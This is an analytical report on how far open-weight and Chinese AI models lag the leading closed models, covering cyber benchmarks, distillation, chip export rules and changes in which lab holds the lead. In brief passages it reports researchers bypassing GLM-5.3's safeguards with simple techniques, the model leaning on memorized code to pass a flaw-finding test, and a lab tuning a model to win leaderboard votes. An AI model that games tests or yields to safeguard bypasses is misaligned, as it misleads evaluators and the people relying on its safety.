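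In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on the cyber index, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4, from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5, from April. The six-to-seven-month gap seems to be counted back from October. Counted from GLM-5.3's announcement in August, it is four to five months. Both figures are correct, but the longer one includes the two months in which no open-weight developer released anything better.

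In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, measured by release date, was four months behind the frontier on 70 short tasks and nearly seven months behind on simulated multi-step attacks. AISI trusts the second figure less because it used few simulations. In 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 a task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI warned that it could not predict from this result whether open-weight developers would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made.

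In the spring, the research group Lyptus found a similar gap, with open models about 5.7 months behind on a set of 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. These estimates rest on different tests, so they do not show whether Mythos Preview widened the gap. The withheld model did raise the level that open models have to reach, though. In October the best closed models were 11 points ahead of GLM-5.3.

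GLM-5.3 nearly matched the leading models on easier tests but was far behind on harder ones. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests work on known flaws, and beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch suspects that the best models have already reached the practical maximum on CyberGym, so similar scores there are weak evidence of equal ability. By Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5 and 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

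The difference was larger still for another open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the American and British safety institutes tested Kimi K3 in July, it did not achieve the most serious kind of break-in on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

Memorized code also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on finding flaws that the firm's researchers had planted in public code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs the firm examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models do this too, which inflates scores generally and makes gaps between models less certain. In Irregular's separate test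 of 13 simulated attacks, GLM-5.3 completed three at least once, the firm's best result for an open-weight model.

Anthropic presented GLM-5.3 as closer to Mythos Preview than Epoch's index suggests. Five months after Mythos Preview was announced, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models like it "have now arrived". They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and had withheld Mythos Preview on the grounds that others would soon catch up. Their claim is easier to defend if it means that GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of work, even if less often. Epoch's own experiment supports that reading, since GLM-5.3 turned newly published security fixes into working attacks on six older versions of a popular web browser, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

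The same Anthropic researchers bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot monitor users or withdraw the model. Defenders therefore have until the gap closes to prepare, and Glasswing partners used the time to find more than 10,000 flaws.

### What public comparisons miss

Comparisons of public models date each model from when it goes on sale. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, but the public could not buy a model of that class until Claude Fable 5 came out on June 9, 105 days later. On December 3, Raschka put the best open-weight model 93 days behind. Counting from first internal use would roughly double a gap of that size for a model held back as long as Mythos Preview.

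Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that this effect "massively flatters" Chinese developers, because American companies spend months testing a finished model while Chinese ones use those months to raise their scores. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore very likely have much stronger private models than Z.ai and Moonshot. But releasing models sooner may become a real advantage for the Chinese companies if AI systems need user data to improve themselves.

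Since June, Anthropic has sold one version of its strongest model and restricted another. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two forms of the same model. Fable 5 has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A small number of trusted partners get Mythos 5 without the relevant safeguards. A cyber test of Fable 5 therefore measures its safeguards as well as its ability. Anthropic did the same with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in the autumn. It found that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on almost every cyber test it reported.

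Other developers have begun to stagger their releases, usually for shorter periods. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners 13 days before releasing it to the public. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and published the weights two weeks later, though Baptista and Chen report that it presented the launch as a challenge to Anthropic's policy of restricted access. Outside testers can measure these models once they are public, but their comparisons leave out a laboratory's best model if it is never announced.

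## Open-weight and Chinese developers: followers a few months behind

In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber ability. Most measures of general ability put fast followers three to six months behind. The followers fall into two overlapping groups, open-weight developers and Chinese developers. Most of the strongest open-weight developers are Chinese: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba. But Alibaba keeps its best models closed, and the American companies Amazon and Meta have published weights.

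According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the ECI since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

### The lag by date

In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months, or about 7 points on the ECI. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, roughly the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

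Raschka instead measures each model's backward-looking gap on the day its weights became public, using an index from Artificial Analysis that puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Moonshot published the weights on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight developer had released anything better in the meantime. Amazon published the weights of Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on December 1. Ergo scored 323, level with Claude Fable 5 from June, which put it 177 days behind on December 3.

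| Date | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Average on the ECI, Epoch AI | 3 months |
| May 2026 | Average on the ECI since January, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| About May 2026 | 17 separate benchmarks | 4 to 6 months on public ones, 8 to 10 on private ones |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 on an Artificial Analysis index, *How far behind is open-source AI?* | 3.4 months |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 on the ECI, scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
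| September 2026 | Furniture-assembly test, Epoch AI | About 7 months |
| December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Raschka | 93 days |
| December 3, 2026 | Amazon Ergo, Raschka | 177 days |

A developer's lag is shortest on the day it releases a model, then grows by a day every day until the developer's next release. If a developer published a model that was 64 days behind and then nothing better for 100 days, its lag over that period would average 114 days. Raschka's release-day figures are therefore lower than an average over the same years would be.

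Epoch's average rose only slightly, from three months to four, and Epoch rescored the models in between. OpenAI's o3 was about 6 points behind GPT-5 in the October table, but the two were less than 3 points apart in the May table.

### Two gaps on one day

The backward-looking and forward-looking gaps can differ a lot, as they did on August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. In Epoch AI's May table, GPT-5 scores 150.0. The best open-weight model that day, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 from two weeks earlier, scores 145.8.

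The backward-looking gap starts on April 16, with the release of o3, the first closed model to reach Qwen3's level. o3 scored 147.3, and the gap was 113 days, or 3.7 months.

The forward-looking gap runs from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to the first open-weight model that reached its level, so nobody could have measured it at the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached 146.5 in December, and Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5 on April 7, 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed it on April 20, with 151.6. The forward-looking gap was 256 days, or 8.4 months, more than twice the backward-looking one. It was so long because open-weight models had improved by less than a point between late July and early December.

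These dates depend on small differences in score. The 90% range for GPT-5 runs from 146 to 158. Kimi K2.5 scored less than 2 points below GPT-5, and if we count the two as level, the forward-looking gap falls to 5.7 months.

### Why private tests show a longer lag

Around May 2026, the researchers who run the WeirdML test collected results from 17 benchmarks, nine with public questions and eight with private ones. At fixed scores on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, they measured the time between the first closed model to reach that score and the first open-weight model to do so. They kept about 110 of these measurements, excluding cases where an untested model would probably have reached the score first.

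This method tends to give longer lags than Raschka's because it counts every gap that a new model closes, including old ones. On the ECI, Kimi K2.6 scored above GPT-5 and below Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier. Raschka's method would start counting from the first closed model that matched or beat Kimi K2.6's score, while the WeirdML researchers' method would also count the 8.4 months it took to pass GPT-5. The WeirdML researchers recorded a ten-month lag for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, but agreed that the model as a whole was closer to the frontier than that.

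Open-weight models trail by less on public benchmarks than on private ones. The WeirdML researchers suspect this is because open-weight developers train on tasks that closely imitate public tests and leave some of the tests' own questions in the training text. Closed developers can do the same, but they probably have more paying customers and more varied data, so they depend less on benchmark scores. The researchers speculate that the gap on real work is even longer than the 8 to 10 months on private tests.

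Some features of private testing exaggerate the lag. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies that promise not to store data, and those companies sometimes run the models badly. Closed models may also have an unfair advantage on some private tests. OpenAI has had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and ARC's questions pass through the developers' own servers during testing.

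The private figure is probably still the better guide to unfamiliar work. Epoch AI's furniture test in the table above was a new kind of task, using 60 photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and it gave a lag of about seven months. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their set of mostly public benchmarks, but that their firm still prefers Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to the limits of benchmarks.

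### Making up for a tenth of the computing power

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined, and OpenAI spent even more. Epoch AI considered whether a poorer developer might make up the difference by inventing faster, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the leaders, since a tenfold gap stays tenfold if both sides double their efficiency.

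A shortage of chips could make a developer more inventive. Small training runs cost less when they fail, so a poorer laboratory can take more risks. DeepSeek, for example, invented both the reinforcement learning algorithm behind R1 and a way to cut the memory a running model needs. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports a newer example from Z.ai, which claimed in November that a new design let its 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size.

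Epoch thinks the richer laboratories probably still invent faster. Testing whether an idea works at large scale takes a lot of computing power, and some inventions, such as the Transformer, save more computing power as models grow. The richer laboratories can also pay more for talent. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for price differences between the countries. The biggest recent inventions, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

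Copying is quick, as R1 showed, but it helps the leaders too. Epoch cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. The benefit is real but much too small to replace nine tenths of a firm's budget.

Epoch's evidence most strongly supports distillation. Strictly, distillation means training a student model on all the probabilities that a larger model assigns to each possible next word. In the looser sense now common, the student learns only from the larger model's written answers, which any user can collect. DeepSeek, for example, trained versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on answers from its own R1.

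| Model | Active parameters | AIME (school maths contest) | MATH (maths problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

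Active parameters are the part of a model that processes each word. The smallest model kept most of R1's score on MATH but fell to 34% on GPQA, where guessing would give 25%. Epoch estimates that distillation cut the computing power needed for a given MATH score at least a hundredfold, but only severalfold for a given GPQA score.

Distillation also needs little text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 worked examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. Anthropic accused MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with Claude, which would be about 100 billion tokens if each exchange averaged 10,000 tokens.

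But distilled models may do well on the tests they were trained for and worse on others. A leader can keep its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. And a developer that wants a model to reason well on many kinds of tasks will probably still have to run its own large-scale reinforcement learning.

Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power several-fold without closing it, and that the other two methods add little because they help the leaders about as much. If "several-fold" means fourfold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would perform as if it had two fifths.

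Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eleventh of Epoch's speculative estimate for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out five and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 2 points lower. Part of the reduction in compute came from general progress in training methods, which was available to all developers. Even so, this rough comparison suggests that a developer with a tenth of the training compute falls about half a year behind but can still compete.

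### How a lag can hold steady

Under the stock-and-rate model, a leader that builds faster every year should keep extending its lead, yet the followers have stayed a similar distance behind. The model treats the follower's building rate as independent of the leader, but distillation and copying help a follower more when there is more to learn.

Suppose that the leader gains 14 points a year and the follower gains 6 by its own efforts. Suppose also that learning from the leader gives the follower 1 more point a year for every point of the gap between them. When the gap is small, the follower learns little and falls behind. When it is large, the follower learns a lot and catches up. The gap settles where the two sides gain equally fast:

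steady gap = (leader's gain − follower's own gain) ÷ points learned per point of gap

With these numbers, the gap settles at 8 points. Changing any of them moves the gap to a new level, where it stays. The table's figures are illustrations, not forecasts.

| What changes | Steady gap | Backward-looking gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 points | 7 months |
| The follower learns half as much from the leader | 16 points | 14 months |
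| The follower's own gains fall from 6 points to 3 | 11 points | 9 months |
| Both of these happen | 22 points | 19 months |
| The leader's gains rise from 14 points to 20 | 14 points | 8 months |

### What could lengthen the lag

Closed developers have become better at stopping distillation. In September, Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude that it linked to suspected distillation by Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). If those exchanges were as long as the ones MiniMax allegedly collected, they came to about 2 trillion tokens, 500 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1.

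Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but released the smaller GLM-5.4 instead. An unnamed source in The Business Times said GLM-5.5 was late partly because of better safeguards against distillation. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that their lag could grow from 3–6 months to 9 months if they lost distillation completely. In the steady-gap formula, a lag that roughly doubles means that the follower learns about half as much from the leaders, so DeepSeek's estimate implies that distillation supplies about half of what it learns from them.

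The second threat is to the followers' access to chips. For years, American export controls have barred Chinese companies from buying the best Nvidia chips, but the companies could rent them in other countries. The Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls issued a rule to stop these rentals, and the rule took effect on November 19, 2026 (BIS, 2026).

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that requires suppliers of advanced chips to get a licence if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold is a total processing performance of 12 million, which BIS calculates from chip speed and which equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that share their work over a network count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers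 above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

DeepSeek ran R1's reinforcement learning on 512 chips, which is under the 750-chip threshold, but the 2.7 million chip-hours used to train V3 would keep 750 chips busy for five months. The newer Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as V3, according to the Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026). Followers can therefore still rent enough chips to experiment and copy methods, but not enough to train a model of that size in a reasonable time.

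In the week of the announcement, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. It usually goes six months between major releases and expects that to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. The longer interval would add about three months to its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before, because each model would go longer before being replaced. GLM-5.5 may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later for the same reason.

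Unnamed people reported these expectations, and the rule has not yet had time to change what any model can do. Followers may also find ways around it. In July, Stan's *White House* (2026) reported that an American official had accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models to build Kimi K3, and that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. In November, Stan's *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (2026) described a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, that would be 256 chips, which is useful for experiments but far too few to replace a data centre abroad.

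The leaders' spending may matter more than any rule. American companies are building data centres that will each hold millions of chips, while Chinese chipmakers still trail. Epoch AI therefore thinks the lag is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It quotes Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief executive, as saying the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

### The case that the lag will shrink

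Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that followers are catching up faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first leading closed model of each. By their count, this lag has halved with every era. The last two columns below compare the lag with how often the leading laboratories released new models.

| Era | Closed model to match | Time to match it | Average time between leaders' releases | Leaders' releases in that time |
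|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | About 17 months | 213 days | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The halving of the time to match rests on only three cases, and the choice of starting model is a matter of judgement. If the agent era starts with GPT-5.2 instead, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests, the time to match is six months. More importantly, the leaders' releases sped up even more than the followers did. By the time an open-weight model matched the first model of an era, the leaders had gone through between two and three further release intervals, about as many in 2026 as in 2024.

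Longer safety testing by American companies might explain part of the halving, but Cloutier and colleagues argue that long delays are not new, since OpenAI held GPT-4 back for 218 days.

Moonshot's recent record also suggests that followers can stay close to the frontier. When Kimi K3 came out, Interconnects judged that it had cut the gap, usually put at six to nine months, to about three to five. R1 had come close to the frontier because DeepSeek adopted a new method unusually early, whereas Kimi K3 did so by scaling up data, training environments and other well-known inputs. Moonshot launched an upgraded Kimi in late October, and China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, the 64-day lag was the shortest among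 the major releases Raschka lists. But a developer that keeps up by scaling known methods depends more on chips than one that finds a shortcut, so the November rule threatens Moonshot's approach more than it would have threatened R1.

Trend-line forecasts of whether Chinese models will overtake American ones depend on the index. scaling01 found that if both trends continued, the best Chinese models would pass the American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on the ECI. Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about autumn 2025. scaling01's explanations include distillation, the ease of following someone else's direction, and training aimed at a popular public index. On the ECI, Z.ai was gaining about 16 points a year and Moonshot 14, about the same as OpenAI, while Anthropic was gaining 25. Those rates suggest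 that the two Chinese laboratories are staying about as far behind OpenAI and falling further behind Anthropic.

A follower can also lag without a shortage of chips. Amazon can buy whatever Nvidia chips it likes, yet on December 3 its model Ergo was 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro, though Amazon may have spent modestly on it.

### Is a steady lag entrenchment?

For American developers as a group, the steady lag is a weak form of entrenchment, even though the followers have not dropped out. Reasoning models and agents were both jumps, and the United States kept its lead through both. R1 brought followers closer for a few months, but the lag then returned to several months.

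Because progress has sped up, the same lag in months now means a larger gap in capability. At the recent pace Epoch AI measured, four months of progress adds nearly 5 points, compared with 2 before reasoning models.

The leaders are only weakly entrenched because they have to keep improving their models to stay ahead. If every American laboratory had stopped improving its models after GPT-5, open-weight developers would have caught up in about eight months, or sooner if having less to learn from had not slowed them. By contrast, an air force that stopped developing stealth aircraft for eight months would have lost almost none of its lead.

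The leaders have not driven the followers out of the market either, whereas rising costs drove most firms out of advanced chipmaking. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts AI models for others, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's service for developers handled at the end of March. Many customers accept a model a few months behind the best if it is cheap enough. Their fees help pay for the followers' next models, but so far are far below the leaders' budgets.

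## The largest laboratories: whether first place brings more data, chips and researchers

American laboratories have kept a lead of several months over Chinese ones, but no single American laboratory has kept first place. Since mid-2025 it has passed back and forth among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Leads could compound, because a better model attracts users, whose questions and corrections can serve as training data. It also brings in revenue to pay for chips, and researchers like to work where the best model is. If these effects were strong, one company should be pulling away by now.

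### Who has led since mid-2025

The company in first place on the ECI has changed five times since June 2025. The entries up to June 2026 come from data Epoch AI collected on September 1.

| Company | Took first place | Record-setting models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Already first in June 2025 | o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 18, 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | December 11, 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
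| Anthropic | June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 |
| OpenAI | By September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Anthropic | November 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 |

OpenAI set seven of the nine records between June 2025 and June 2026, which suggests its position may be entrenched, but its largest lead of that year lasted only 47 days. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, nearly 6 points more than any rival's public model, or about five months of progress at the recent pace. Claude Fable 5 then scored 162.5. Anthropic caught up that quickly because its staff had been using a model of that class since February.

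The top models' scores are often too close to show which is ahead, as with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Fable 5.2 took a 5-point lead in November, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later, and the two roughly tie on the ECI. Hong (2026) found a much larger gap in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested them on tasks from Epoch's own work. Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, though neither model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

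The Artificial Analysis index shows faster changes. On September 4, 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 led and GPT-6 Astra was second (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google ranked seventh among the laboratories, also behind Meta, xAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. It had released nothing above Flash, its range of smaller and cheaper models, for more than seven months. On September 30, its Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra, and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) described Google as "back as one of the top three labs". Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google had the best model.

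Google therefore went from seventh to first in 54 days. Only selected users could try Carbon then, so it did not lead among public models. By November 17, Fable 5.2 was first and GPT-6.2 Astra second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's next model, Gemini 4 Neon, entered in third place a day later. It scored one point more than Carbon and was Google's fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

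In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall on November 26 on GDPx, a benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, but thought it bad at software engineering. Results on other tests are similarly mixed. Lee split the ECI by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and found that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. On the day Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index, models from Moonshot, Meta and xAI all beat it on Artificial Analysis's test of office work.

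Three companies have held the lead over about three and a half years, and each has lost it at least once. A lead in one subject seems to last longer than an overall lead.

### Is the field closing up?

Lower-ranked models have moved closer to the best one on Arena, which changes in first place alone would not show. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used ratings from Arena users' votes to follow 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. From July 2024 onwards, the gap between the best model and the 10th-best fell by 53%, the gap to the 20th by 61%, and the gap to the 50th by 66%.

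Raman and colleagues also counted companies, because one company with many models could take many of the top places in the table. The number of companies within 100 points of the leader grew 2.4-fold. A 100-point lead on this kind of scale means people prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

Raman and colleagues then asked whether developers improve most where they trail. In eight categories, including coding, mathematics and creative writing, they measured how far a developer was behind its best rival before each release and how much it gained with the release. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 developers with enough releases to study, and they found that noise in the ratings could not fully explain it.

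The calculation gives each developer its own average rate of improvement in each category, so the result shows that a developer gains more when it is further behind than usual. It does not show that followers eventually catch up, because a follower that always trails by about 50 points would also fit the finding.

In their mathematical model, gaps close completely if two conditions hold. The gain from each extra unit of investment must shrink towards nothing, which eventually slows the leader. The followers, taken together across all developers and categories, must also close at least a fixed share of their gaps in each period. If a follower closed 48% of its gap with every release while the leader stood still, a gap of 100 points would fall to 52, then 27, then 14.

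Followers can close their gaps at that rate only if they still have room to improve by spending more, and the further behind they are, the more room they need. Competition must also reward the improvement, and costs must not rise too steeply. A laboratory that cannot buy advanced chips at any price may lack that room, because extra money does little for it.

The requirement that returns shrink is also doubtful for AI, since progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) sped up with reasoning models. A new method can make investment more productive again, and AI that does AI research could do the same. Gaps between developers can then reopen.

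Raman and colleagues do not claim that leaderboards cause developers to converge, since competition and model development influence each other. Their evidence also comes from votes, and voters may be unable to tell two very good answers apart. Developers can also tune models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which took second place on Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked far lower.

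The ECI, which relies on harder tests, shows no such convergence among the leading companies. The fifth-best company's top model was 2.8 points behind the best in mid-August 2024 and 6.1 points behind two years later. Each gap equaled five to six months of progress at the pace of the time. The top two companies have also separated from the rest. In August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were within a point of each other, while Moonshot, in third place, trailed Anthropic by 5 points. Ordinary users may therefore see little difference among ten or twenty models even though two or three companies are still well ahead on difficult work.

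### Do more users make a better model?

User data does not seem decisive, because the companies with the largest audiences have not always had the best models. OpenAI's record partly supports a link, since ChatGPT has been the most popular chatbot since 2022 and OpenAI has led most often. But Google ranked seventh in September 2026 despite having 900 million Gemini users, and Meta has never led, although its apps reach billions of people. Anthropic has far fewer users than any of them.

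The kind of use may matter more than the amount. The investment firm InterCapital reports that about 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from business customers, the reverse of OpenAI's mix. Much of this business use is programming, where tests often show whether an answer was right, so it could provide better training data than casual conversation. This could explain Anthropic's strength in software engineering, but programmers may instead have chosen Claude because it was already good at programming. Public evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations.

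Developers can also learn only from data that customers let them keep. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists concerns about data retention among the reasons Anthropic's sales growth slowed in the summer. Collecting more data can therefore drive customers away.

Usage is also spreading across more companies. Raman and colleagues studied traffic on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. Models within 150 Arena points of the leader handled 70% of the text, so customers do prefer strong models. But the effective number of developers whose models were used, a count that gives little weight to those with tiny shares, grew 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter carries only part of the world's AI traffic, and its users switch models more easily than most. Of the three ways a lead might compound, user data has the weakest evidence.

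### From a better model to revenue and chips

Revenue is easier to trace because Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026 in an S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. The table lists Anthropic's annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) and the company that led the ECI at each date. The revenue figures up to May come from InterCapital, and those for July and October come from the research firm Sacra.

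| Date | Anthropic's annualised revenue | First on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | $87 million | OpenAI |
| End of 2024 | $1 billion | OpenAI |
| End of 2025 | $9 billion | OpenAI |
| About April 2026 | $30 billion | OpenAI |
| Late May 2026 | $47 billion | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | $65 billion | Anthropic |
| October 2026 | $80 billion | OpenAI |

Anthropic's revenue grew about 900-fold while another company usually had the highest score on a general index. Customers were evidently paying for something other than the top score, most likely a model that was very good at programming. Taking first place overall did not bring a burst of sales either. Revenue rose by 144% between the first and second quarters of 2026, before Fable 5 could have contributed much, then by 47% in the third quarter.

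Mowshowitz attributes much of the slower summer to models that customers disliked (Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) and to the strength of GPT-6 Astra, though he also mentions claims of a seasonal dip. If he is right, sales respond within months to changes in models' relative quality, so the effect that helps a leader grow can also quickly reverse.

Revenue then helped Anthropic get chips. In 2026 it agreed to take up to five gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and five more from Google and Broadcom, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Amazon also promised to invest another $25 billion. Anthropic has raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion when it filed, so it has paid for most of its computing power out of sales. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's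 revenue now exceeds its computing costs, and thinks it has replaced OpenAI as the leading brand "for now".

Mowshowitz estimates Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or ten years of revenue at October's rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic must honour these contracts while its customers can leave at any time. A company that buys chips because it is ahead is betting that it will keep enough of its lead to pay for them.

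OpenAI made a larger bet earlier. In November 2025 Sam Altman said that it expected annualised revenue above $20 billion by the end of the year and had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, some 70 times that revenue. OpenAI therefore obtained its chips more on the promise of future sales than with revenue from its earlier lead. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investor demand for its shares was said to have fallen, and that its finances were reportedly weaker than Anthropic's.

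A popular model also needs chips to answer its users, which leaves fewer for research. Epoch AI's collection *AI scaling* includes an estimate that demand for AI-generated text is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. A developer with fewer customers can use a larger share of its chips to develop its next model.

The leaders have not cornered the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft controlled much of the rest and could direct more of it to a single model, as Google did after GPT-4. The largest data centres are also soon surpassed. The record for capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and by June 2026 it was almost nine times as high. A company's lead in computing power therefore depends mostly on how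 fast it builds, as Britain's lead in battleships eventually did.

### How much computing power a leading model needs

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, which encouraged developers to train ever larger models. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 4, 2026), he wrote that better algorithms have produced most of the recent growth in capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Outside estimates of the computation used had usually been too high.

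A training run of 10^26 operations is no longer expensive for a large company. At the price and efficiency of DeepSeek's R1, it would cost about $140 million, less than 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and the largest may be exceptions. In a LessWrong discussion of the figures started by backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), another user, Vladimir Nesov, argued that the figures are consistent with Mythos and Fable having used more. The statement therefore does not settle whether Mythos Preview owed its jump to its size.

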